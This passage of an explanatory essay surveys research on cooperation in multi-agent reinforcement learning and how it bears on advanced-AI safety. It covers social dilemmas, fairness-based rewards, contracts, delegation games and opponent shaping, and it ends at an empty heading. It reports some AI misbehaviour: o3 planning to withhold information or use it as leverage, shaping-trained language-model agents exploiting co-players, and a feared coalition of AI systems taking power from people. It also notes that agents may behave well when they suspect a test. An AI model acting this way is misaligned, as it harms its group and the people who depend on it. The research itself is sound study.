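# What research on cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning contributes to the safety of advanced AI

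## What multi-agent reinforcement learning studies and why it was linked to AI safety

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains two or more artificial agents together in a shared environment, where each agent adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward. Much of the field's fame comes from contests such as StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A smaller group of researchers studies when learning agents cooperate in situations where each agent's interest only partly conflicts with the group's. In 2020 several researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI took an interest in this work on cooperation. They argued that powerful AI systems will have to deal with one another, and that failures between them could be catastrophic. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether experiments in toy worlds are relevant to that risk.

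### Reward, policies and Markov games

Reinforcement learning in its basic form has a single agent. At every step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. The agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now.

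Once there is a second learner, the standard description is a Markov game. It consists of

- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of every possible next state from the current state and the actions of all players;
- a reward function for each player, which also depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

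In most of the experiments below the players see only part of the state, so the game also needs an observation function that fixes what each one sees. Player $i$ then tries to maximise its expected discounted reward,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that player $i$ receives at step $t$, given the state and the actions of all players at that step. The whole difficulty sits in the other players' actions. My reward depends on what you do, and you are changing what you do because you are learning too.

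Because each player in a Markov game has its own reward function, the game can describe any mixture of shared and opposed interests. The players are a team if their reward functions are identical and pure rivals if the functions always sum to zero, and everything in between is a mixed-motive game.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest mixed-motive game in which self-interested play leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated. It has one state and two actions per player, and the table lists player 1's payoff first.

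| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability $q$. Player 1's average payoff is then $3q$ from cooperating and $5q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 4q$ from defecting. Defecting yields $1 + q$ more, which is always between 1 and 2, so player 1 does better within the round by defecting, however likely player 2 is to cooperate.

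Suppose two agents learn this game, each treating the other as part of the environment, and both begin by choosing at random. Each earns 2.25 a round on average. Defection yields 3 and cooperation 1.5, so both policies move towards defection. As they do, $q$ falls for both agents and both actions yield less, but defection always yields more than cooperation. The agents end at mutual defection with 1 each, less than half of what they earned by acting at random, even though both followed the reward at every step.

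This derivation holds $q$ fixed while player 1 chooses. A co-player that remembers the last round and reciprocates would change the calculation, because cooperating in this round could then raise $q$ in the next. Independent learners that play without memory cannot benefit from this effect.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of a class of games called social dilemmas, in which greed or fear gives each player a reason to defect, although all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Greed is a motive when defecting against a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation (5 rather than 3). Fear is a motive when cooperating against a defector yields less than mutual defection (0 rather than 1). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, but either one is enough to make a game a social dilemma.

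### From single choices to conduct over time

A matrix like this treats cooperation as a single choice. According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), earlier work on social dilemmas mostly used such matrices, and more recent studies extended them over time and space. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues did this at the AI company DeepMind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They objected to the matrix because real cooperation unfolds over time, comes in degrees, and has to be carried out as well as chosen, often by someone who can see only part of what is going on.

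Their game Gathering is a gridworld, a small simulated world of square cells. Two agents move around collecting apples, each worth a reward of 1, and a collected apple grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no reward, so the only reason to shoot is to collect apples without competition. Each agent had its own neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by present standards.

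The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often the agents fired. The agents learned to be highly aggressive when apples were scarce or tagged agents stayed out for a long time, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. Leaving each other alone is almost inevitable in the richest settings, because apples reappear faster than one agent can pick them, so an agent gains nothing by removing the other.

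To check that Gathering contained a social dilemma, the team took peaceful policies from the easy settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings, played them against each other, and put the average rewards in two-by-two tables. Most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. But the tables left out how hard each behavior was to learn. Larger networks made the agents in Gathering more aggressive, apparently because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a companion hunting game, Wolfpack, where two predators earn more by catching the prey together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative because the joint hunt was the harder skill. Prisoner's Dilemmas turned up in both games, so nobody could have predicted from the payoffs alone whether larger networks would increase or reduce cooperation.

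In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) went from two players to five, using two games that later researchers have often reused. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the water, and each episode starts with too much for any apples to grow. Someone has to leave the field and clean, which earns no reward, while the others wait for the apples. In Harvest, the apples are there from the start, and the danger is overpicking. An empty cell with three or more apples nearby has a 5% chance per step of growing a new one. With one apple nearby the chance is 0.5%, and with none it is zero, so a patch picked bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. In both games an agent can fine another, which takes 50 reward from the target and 1 from the agent imposing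 the fine.

Groups of ordinary selfish learners failed at both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were learning to maximise, borrowing a model of fairness from behavioural economics:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $N$ is the number of players, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are running totals of reward in which older rewards count for less. The $\alpha$ term subtracts from the agent's reward when others are ahead, and the $\beta$ term does so when the agent itself is ahead. The researchers loosely called these two penalties envy and guilt.

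The main result was that the added terms produced cooperation, but a different term worked in each game. Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents began cleaning steadily and the collective return (the sum of everyone's rewards) rose sharply. In Harvest, envy worked, and a single envious agent was enough because it fined the agents that overpicked, though the group lost a huge share of its reward to fines. Hughes and colleagues also conceded that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable", since the method worked only when nearly every agent was guilty.

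Neither project set out to make powerful AI safe. Leibo and colleagues wanted to know what social effects a given learning rule produces, and hoped the method would help model real dilemmas over shared resources. The 2018 team wanted to understand which individual tendencies let groups of humans cooperate, and to build agents with the same tendencies.

### Three agendas of 2020

Three research agendas linked the field to catastrophic risk, and the earliest appeared in January 2020. It came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering from AI and regards conflict, especially strategic threats made by powerful AI systems or their users, as one of the most important sources of that risk. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is about systems that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural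 or industrial revolution did. Clifton worries that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the power of the parties. Machines might also be able to bind themselves to a threat or a promise, rewrite themselves, or inspect one another in ways that humans cannot, and it isn't clear whether that would make conflict rarer or worse.

Clifton expected the architectures of advanced AI systems to be quite different from those of 2020, but still saw a use for experiments on existing learners and cited Gathering and Wolfpack as suitable test beds. Some features of deep learning may persist, in which case the experiments bear directly on the later systems. If they do not persist, the work may still lay the groundwork for studying more advanced systems. Both reasons are claims about what is plausible, and no experiment supported them.

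In June 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examined how 29 research directions bear on human extinction. It sorted them by how many human stakeholders delegate to how many AI systems, from one-to-one up to many-to-many. It placed MARL under delegation by one human party to several systems, where people need to recognise what relationships form between the systems. For example, a war between AI systems could leave the planet unsurvivable for people, and an unexpected coalition of AI systems could take power away from them.

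Critch and Krueger proposed studying such relationships by repeatedly examining social dilemmas using "the leading AI development paradigm in a given year or decade" and classifying the behaviour that emerges. In 2020 this meant deep reinforcement learners, and they cited work by Leibo and colleagues as an example. On this view, individual gridworld results soon become dated, and repeating the studies as the paradigm changes has more lasting value. They thought failure would be informative too, because if the relationships proved too complicated to arrange safely, researchers could advise building at most one very powerful system. They were uneasy about their own proposal because building interesting multi-agent systems first and understanding them later becomes less safe as the systems get stronger, so they wanted theory from economics and game theory alongside the experiments.

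The third agenda has the closest ties to the experiments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, December 2020) has eight authors, four of whom (Hughes, Leibo, McKee and Graepel) had worked on Cleanup and Harvest. It proposes a research field aimed at helping individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It groups the necessary capabilities under understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. Its examples range from self-driving cars merging in traffic to pandemic preparedness, so catastrophe between AI systems is a much smaller part of this agenda than of the other two. It also has a chapter on the possible downsides of cooperative skill.

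Part of the case was that MARL had focused too much on games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort the multi-agent papers that different fields cite, and found that around 10–15% of such citations from machine learning and reinforcement learning went to work on these games, compared with 2% from economics. They acknowledged that this is a rough proxy. Still, pure conflict is rare among possible games and probably rare in life, and an agent trained only on it has no chance to learn to cooperate. They also argued for starting early, because conventions and protocols tend to stick and widely deployed AI systems could lock in bad ones.

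Their proposal distinguishes cooperative AI from most alignment research, which it calls "vertical" because a human has priority and the machine should do what that human intends. Cooperative AI is mainly "horizontal", meaning that it deals with several parties whose wishes all count and takes those wishes as given. The new field was meant to address the possibility that two AI systems could each serve their owners perfectly and still end up in a ruinous fight. But solving the horizontal problem does not by itself make either system serve its owner.

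### The claimed path to safer AI

Together, the agendas suggest how findings from gridworlds could help make the world safer. Four things have to be true for a particular MARL finding to do this.

1. The finding holds beyond the toy. What researchers learn from small networks picking apples has to remain true of far larger systems, trained in other ways and acting in much messier surroundings.
2. It models the conflicts that matter. Clifton cautions that many interactions do not fit simple games. States on the brink of war, for instance, hold private information and can negotiate for months, and neither happens in Gathering.
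3. Those conflicts would not be avoided anyway. Systems capable enough to do great damage to each other may also be capable enough to see that a settlement is cheaper, or their developers may fix the problem for commercial reasons.
4. The benefit reaches humans. Peace among AI systems is worth little to people whom the systems have agreed to exclude, and the coalition that Critch and Krueger feared would be a triumph of cooperation from the inside.

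Even a reader fairly optimistic about each claim in the chain, giving it a 70% chance if the ones before it hold, would put only about 24% on all four. That number is only an illustration, and it is a little pessimistic about the research, because a finding can hold in part and because Clifton's hope of laying groundwork does not require today's results to carry over at all. But a study that shows five agents learning to share an orchard is evidence for at most the beginning of the first claim.

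## Three meanings of a cooperative AI system

In the Cleanup game, a group does well only if somebody stops collecting apples to clean the water. Hughes and colleagues got agents to do this by making them averse to being ahead of the others. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) succeeded in the same game with agents that cared only about their own reward, by letting them sign contracts under which the others give an agent some of their reward for each piece of waste it removes. Both groups might look much the same to an observer, with some agents cleaning while others eat, but only the selfish agents depend on a contract for their reason to clean.

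So "cooperative" can describe at least three properties of an AI system:

- Cooperative capability is the ability to find, agree on and carry out jointly beneficial outcomes, whatever the agent wants.
- Cooperative disposition is a tendency to give weight to others' interests, or to keep to cooperative conduct when defecting would pay.
- Cooperation with humans means that the system works with people towards outcomes those people want.

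A system can have any one of these without the other two. A negotiator may strike excellent deals with other machines and still cheat them, or its owner, whenever it can get away with it. An agent may want everyone to do well but be very bad at working out who should clean. An assistant may do exactly what its user asks, yet care about no one else and be unable to bargain with other people's assistants. Greater general ability doesn't seem to make a system more disposed to cooperate, either. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where players choose whether to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, language models trained to reason cooperated less than ordinary ones.

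The field's definitions often combine these properties. An employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation collected six descriptions of the field in a personal post, *Cooperative AI*, and found no agreed definition. The post's preferred definition of cooperative intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which combines a skill with a result that a selfish agent has no reason to want. A reader commented that some traits do fall in between. Being good at building trust is a skill, but the AI that is best at it probably can't also be the best liar.

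### One outcome, two explanations

Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 against 0 when only one defects. Suppose an agent adds $w$ times its co-player's payoff to its own, so that it maximises

$$u_i = r_i + w\,r_j.$$

| The co-player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects | $5w$ | $1 + w$ | $w > 1/4$ |
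| cooperates | $3 + 3w$ | $5$ | $w > 2/3$ |

Cooperating with a defector takes less concern for others than cooperating with a cooperator. Against a defector, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, while against a cooperator it lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by only 3. For $w$ between the two thresholds, the agent therefore does the opposite of whatever the other player does, and two such agents can settle into a pattern where one exploits the other and neither prefers to change. Above 2/3, the agent cooperates with everybody, including defectors.

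Guilt, by contrast, makes an agent cooperate only with a cooperator. Under the guilt term of Hughes and colleagues, an agent that defects against a cooperator ends up 5 ahead and values the outcome at $5 - 5\beta$, so it cooperates once $\beta$ exceeds 2/5. No amount of guilt makes it cooperate with a defector, because cooperating would only leave it behind. "Disposition" thus covers motives that lead to opposite conduct towards the same co-player.

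Two selfish agents ($w = 0$) will also cooperate if they can sign a binding agreement that a lone defector gives the cooperator 2.5. Cooperating then yields 3 rather than 2.5 against a cooperator, and 2.5 rather than 1 against a defector, so both agents cooperate. Both are willing to sign because without the agreement they would get 1 each instead of 3. They reach the same outcome as two agents with $w$ above 2/3, even though neither cares about the other.

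Christoffersen and colleagues use a contract of this kind and prove a general result for games in which every agent sees the full state. If the range of possible contracts is rich enough, and no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, total reward is as high as it can be. The proof assumes that only one agent may propose a contract and that no agent can break one, because the environment transfers the reward automatically. The proposer can keep the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused. The "capability" here belongs partly to the agents and partly to the enforcement around them. In the same tests, agents that could give each other reward but could not bind themselves did not escape the Prisoner's Dilemma.

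Contracts are one of several ways to get self-interested agents to cooperate. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) surveys a range of them, beginning with repetition. If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round under the payoffs above, so a player does at least as well by cooperating when the discount factor is at least 1/2. Other ways suit machines better than people. For example, two programs that can read each other's code can each be written to cooperate only if the other is identical, and then neither designer gains by submitting a different program.

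### What each kind of research produces

Researchers who work on conflict between AI systems have said explicitly that Cooperative AI aims to help agents cooperate more effectively with their preferences held fixed, not to make them prosocial. This fits the agenda of Dafoe and colleagues, which takes the parties' wishes as given. On this definition, contracts and commitments are the core of the field. Inequity aversion instead changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so it produces a disposition without changing the agent's ability to reach agreements. The two approaches can be combined at the developer level, since a developer with good means of commitment could promise rivals to build only prosocial agents.

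Reward sharing can reflect either a disposition or a capability. If two agents each give a share $s$ of their reward to the other, each maximises $(1-s)r_i + s\,r_j$. This ranks actions exactly as a weight of $w = s/(1-s)$ on the other's reward would, so a share above 40% has the same effect as $w$ above 2/3. Agents have a cooperative disposition if a designer builds the share into them. They have a cooperative capability if they are selfish and agree to share because mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 and mutual defection only 1. Their conduct in the game is the same in both cases. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) takes the second approach, using agreements that transfer reward but leave every agent free to choose its actions.

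The difference matters most for safety when circumstances change. An agent that cooperates because doing so increases its own reward will stop when it no longer does. An agent with a built-in concern for others may keep cooperating, but a selfish co-player can then exploit it.

### Cooperation and control

Neither property guarantees that people get what they want, and serving people well does not guarantee cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the second point with a service that two AI agents provide together. Each agent picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower of the two determines the quality of the service. Humanity and both agents want the service to be good, but the agent that picks the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4 (2 each if they tie). If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets $6 + 4 = 10$. The other then has reason to drop to 5, and so on,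 until both provide 0 and get 2 each. A bonus of 4 is not small on this scale, but the agents would still undercut each other down to 0 if the scale ran to 700, where the same bonus would be less than 1% of what is at stake.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, turn this into a general framework. In a delegation game, each human hands all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then play a game that affects the humans. Control fails when an agent does not act in line with its own human's preferences, and cooperation fails when the agents do badly together. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take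 it and get 3 each, although splitting up would have given them an average of 4. If the cars' payoffs exactly match their passengers' preferences, control is perfect, but the passengers still get 3 each instead of an average of 4.

The framework splits both problems into alignment and capability, which gives four measures from 0 to 1:

- individual alignment, or how closely an agent's preferences match those of its human;
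- individual capability, or how much of the payoff within its reach an agent gets, given what the others do;
- collective alignment, or how closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the group;
- collective capability, or how far the agents get beyond what self-interested play would give them.

For agents that individually make no mistakes, the last measure is the fraction

$$\frac{W - W_0}{W_\star - W_0},$$

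where $W$ is the average payoff they achieve, $W_0$ the average in the worst equilibrium and $W_\star$ the best possible average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $W_0$ is 1 and $W_\star$ is 3, so selfish agents that learn to make binding agreements go from 0 to 1 without any change in what they want. If both agents have $w$ above 2/3, however, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The numerator and the denominator are then both zero, and the game cannot show whether these agents could have reached an agreement had they needed one.

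Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent: for any fixed values of three and any value of the fourth, some game has that combination. They do not establish how often training produces each combination. They also show that if every agent has exactly its human's preferences and all are perfectly capable, no human can gain without another losing. The gains may still be divided very unevenly, because the agents may give one human's interests more weight than another's.

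### Telling capability from disposition

It is hard to separate these properties just by watching agents play. In simulations on 100 random games, Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment far more accurately than capability, since an agent of fixed ability may never show how much better or worse it could have done. They needed to see the agents acting both alone and together. Even estimating alignment relied on seeing every player's payoffs, which are available in a simulated game but not for a language model whose preferences nobody has written down.

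Experimenters can learn more by intervening, most simply by changing the incentives. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms where they could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the button sent all of an agent's uneaten apples to the other room. Selfish learners left it alone, as expected, but guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only reduce their reward. Skill at striking deals can't explain this, because the agent gets nothing in return. In another game, the button destroyed the apples of a better-off neighbour, and envious agents pressed it although they gained nothing. Envy looked spiteful here, although it had looked public-spirited in Harvest, where it saved the orchard.

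In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran a test of this sort on eight language models from 2025. Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds on tasks that required pieces of information held by other copies. The instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender still had the information afterwards, so any positive $w$ should be enough to make a copy help. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all requests automatically, the remaining failures should reflect unwillingness to answer. When it answered all requests automatically, they should reflect inability to ask for the right things and finish the task. The table shows completed tasks as a share of what perfect play achieves, for four of the models.

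| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared willing to help but unable to do the work, while o3 appeared able but unwilling. Other evidence supports this reading of o3. About 39% of its written thoughts contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and a small payment for each piece sent nearly tripled its output.

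I would not read the middle column as a pure measure of willingness, though.

In normal play, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests truthfully and finished half the tasks, but it finished only 17% when requests were automatic. Automation could not have lowered the score if it had only removed a source of error, so the large number of requests must have changed how the model behaved. A short instruction describing the best procedure (ask for what you need, send when asked, submit at once) also raised o3's output by 83% with payoffs unchanged. Some apparent ill will may therefore be a misunderstanding of the task.

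A different intervention is to remove observation. An agent that cooperates because it fears punishment should stop when nobody can see it, while one that cares about its co-player should continue. This test works only if the agent believes it is unobserved. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one player can send money that triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. A selfish recipient would keep everything. But if the sender can first simulate the recipient, a selfish recipient has good reason to return a generous sum, because it may be in the simulation. Good conduct in a test therefore reveals less about an agent's motives when the agent is better at this kind of reasoning.

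Experimenters can also replace the co-player. The program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself gets a perfect score against itself but defects against any other co-player. A drop in cooperation means different things in different games. In games where all players share one score, nobody has a reason to defect, so failure with a new partner shows a lack of ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a large drop in such games when reinforcement learners play with partners they have not met in training, and a smaller drop for language-model agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same drop could be sensible caution towards a stranger. A co-player that always defects is a more informative replacement there, because a selfish reciprocator soon stops cooperating with it and an agent with a high $w$ does not.

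Most gridworld studies lack these checks. Hughes and colleagues held that no single number can describe a group with mixed incentives, and they reported equality and sustainability alongside the collective return. But all three measure what happened to the group. A high return in Harvest could come from guilt, from an envious agent handing out fines, from contracts, or from the absence of any real conflict. In the two-agent Harvest of Christoffersen and colleagues, selfish learners trained separately did best because the orchard was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way. A low return is also ambiguous because the agents may have been unwilling to share or may never have learned how. And unless people play or have a stake in the outcome, the score is not evidence about cooperation with humans.

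## Two training goals: high collective reward and cooperation that resists exploitation

Despite this ambiguity, most studies of mixed-motive games judge agents by their collective return. For $N$ agents it is

$$R_C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i,$$

where $R^i$ is everything agent $i$ earns in an episode. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, report that the methods they surveyed for such games all treat this sum (or the average, which amounts to the same thing) as important, but that researchers agree on little else about how to measure cooperation. Other measures tend to fit a single game, such as the amount of waste cleared in Cleanup. The sum works in almost any game with mixed motives, and it captures what a social dilemma destroys. Over ten rounds of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 60 between them and two defectors earn 20.

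The sum of the agents' rewards does not depend on how the reward is divided. It is 50 whether two agents each earn 25 or one earns 50 and the other earns nothing. Du and colleagues mention the reward of the worst-off agent as an alternative.

Researchers can also train agents to maximize the group's total reward by giving each agent the group's average reward instead of its own. This turns a social dilemma into a team game, because an agent can no longer gain at the group's expense. But it also makes the learning signal noisier. An agent that idles while the others work gets the same reward as they do, so it may never learn to contribute.

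### Cooperation that a selfish player cannot exploit

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets a different goal. It asks how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation, resist exploitation, and bring round a co-player that would otherwise defect. The first two parts make up exploitation-robust cooperation. Write $V(\pi, \sigma)$ for what policy $\pi$ earns against policy $\sigma$, and $V_{CC}$ for what each player earns when both cooperate throughout. Then $\pi$ has to meet three conditions:

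- with a copy of itself, it earns about $V_{CC}$;
- with other policies that are willing to cooperate, it also earns about $V_{CC}$;
- a selfish co-player that knows $\pi$ and chooses the best reply to it earns little more than it would by cooperating, so $\max_\sigma V(\sigma, \pi) \le V_{CC} + \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.

Self-play tests only the condition about copies. The table compares ten-round totals for a policy that always cooperates and for tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the co-player's last move.

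| Policy | Earns with its own kind | A constant defector earns against it | The best reply earns against it | It earns against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 32 | 27 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat each earn 30 over ten rounds when paired with a copy of themselves, so self-play scores do not distinguish them. A constant defector earns 5 in every round against the unconditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned it 30.

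Tit-for-tat is not perfectly robust here. A co-player that knows when the game ends can earn 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This advantage disappears if neither player knows which round is the last and the chance of another round is always at least 2/3.

The condition about other cooperators rules out policies like the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. That program earns 14 against tit-for-tat, which would have reciprocated cooperation but instead earns 9.

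The two goals can also require opposite behavior. An unconditional cooperator and a constant defector receive a total reward of 50, while tit-for-tat and the same defector receive only $14 + 9 = 23$. Because being exploited yields more than twice the collective return of resisting, an agent trained on the sum would learn to keep cooperating with a defector.

### Who controls the agents

Training agents to maximize their total reward makes sense if one owner controls all of them. A company with a fleet of warehouse robots doesn't care which robot gets credit for a delivery, and it has no reason to install one that exploits the others.

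Rival owners, by contrast, each choose only their own agent, and a firm that deploys an unconditional cooperator earns nothing if its rival deploys a defector. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars that cannot know whether its vehicles will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars, or soon most of the traffic. Its cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers and vehicles in the first case and with one another in the second. The case of rival owners is the more relevant one for AI systems built by competing companies or states, so a high collective return among agents trained together is weak evidence about how those systems would behave.

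In a large game, nobody knows beforehand what full cooperation looks like or how much reward it would yield, and training on shared reward is a way to find out. The resulting policy can also become part of one that resists exploitation. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier work that trained one fully cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then switched between them according to the co-player's conduct, which amounts to tit-for-tat in a complex environment. But rivals may still not choose a cooperative outcome that is known to be reachable, especially when they disagree about which of several such outcomes is fair, a problem that *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out.

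### Shaping what the co-player learns

Foerster and colleagues wanted selfish learners to discover reciprocity for themselves, rather than have designers build it in, as they do when an agent switches between two prepared policies. Their method, LOLA, was the first example of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns by taking into account how its own actions change what a co-player learns. "Opponent" here means any co-player, friendly or not.

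In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where agents remember one round, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Call agent 1's numbers $\theta_1$, the co-player's $\theta_2$, and their expected returns $V_1$ and $V_2$. An ordinary learner takes small steps of size $\delta$ in the direction that raises its own return fastest:

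$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

This treats $\theta_2$ as fixed. LOLA instead predicts that the co-player is about to take an ordinary learning step of its own, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, where $\eta$ is the co-player's step size. Agent 1 then tries to raise its return after that step, which for small steps is approximately

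$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The predicted step depends on $\theta_1$, because the co-player learns from how agent 1 treats it. Taking this dependence into account adds a term to the ordinary update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\!\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2.$$

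In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change to the co-player's policy. The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\!\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$, measures how agent 1 can alter the co-player's incentive to make those changes.

A small calculation shows why this favours reciprocity. Suppose both agents mostly cooperate, and agent 1's probability of cooperating is higher by $d$ after the co-player cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating lowers the co-player's reward by 2 now (3 instead of 5) but raises its expected reward in the next round by $3d$. If the co-player values the next round almost as much as this one, it learns to cooperate once $d$ exceeds 2/3. An agent that puts a weight $w$ on its co-player's reward likewise learns to cooperate once $w$ exceeds 2/3, so a reliable reciprocator can give a selfish co-player the same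 incentive to cooperate as concern for others would. Against a co-player without memory, the ordinary gradient does not push agent 1 to create the gap $d$, but the added term does, because a larger gap moves the co-player's next learning step towards cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on a version of the game in which each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat about 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, the figures fell to −1.17 and 66%.

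LOLA also helped an agent that adopted it alone. A LOLA agent earned −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which earned −1.54, and both did better than ordinary learners did against each other. A more elaborate version, which assumed that its co-player was using LOLA, earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that a plain LOLA agent earned against another. These results are encouraging but fall well short of the best-reply condition, because the would-be exploiter also learned by small gradient steps. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

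To compute the added term, agent 1 needs the co-player's parameters, reward function and learning rule, and estimates of second derivatives from sampled play are noisy. In the Coin Game, a gridworld where picking up a coin of the other agent's colour earns 1 point but takes 2 points from that agent, ordinary learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. When the agents had to infer each other's parameters from observed behaviour, the share fell to about 60%. The lower figure is more relevant to agents with rival owners, because a competitor is unlikely to hand over its model's parameters. Learning-aware methods still typically require access to other agents' policies or gradients, according to *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*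 (2026) still compares methods by whether they need the opponent's actions, policy, payoffs or an assumed learning rule.

The term is also fragile. LOLA assumes that the co-player is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each has a false model of the other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) found that LOLA agents can even leave a stable solution they have already reached, because the added term may be nonzero where the ordinary gradient is zero. That paper's remedy, according to *LOQA* (2024), was to blend LOLA with a more stable learning rule, while COLA addressed the false model of the co-player.

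Shaping is not inherently cooperative. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents trained to shape their co-players exploited every type of co-player they met in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated for longer with co-players that began by defecting, then exploited them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a different shaping method, Advantage Alignment, to language models with the aim of robust cooperation.

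### Testing agents with strangers

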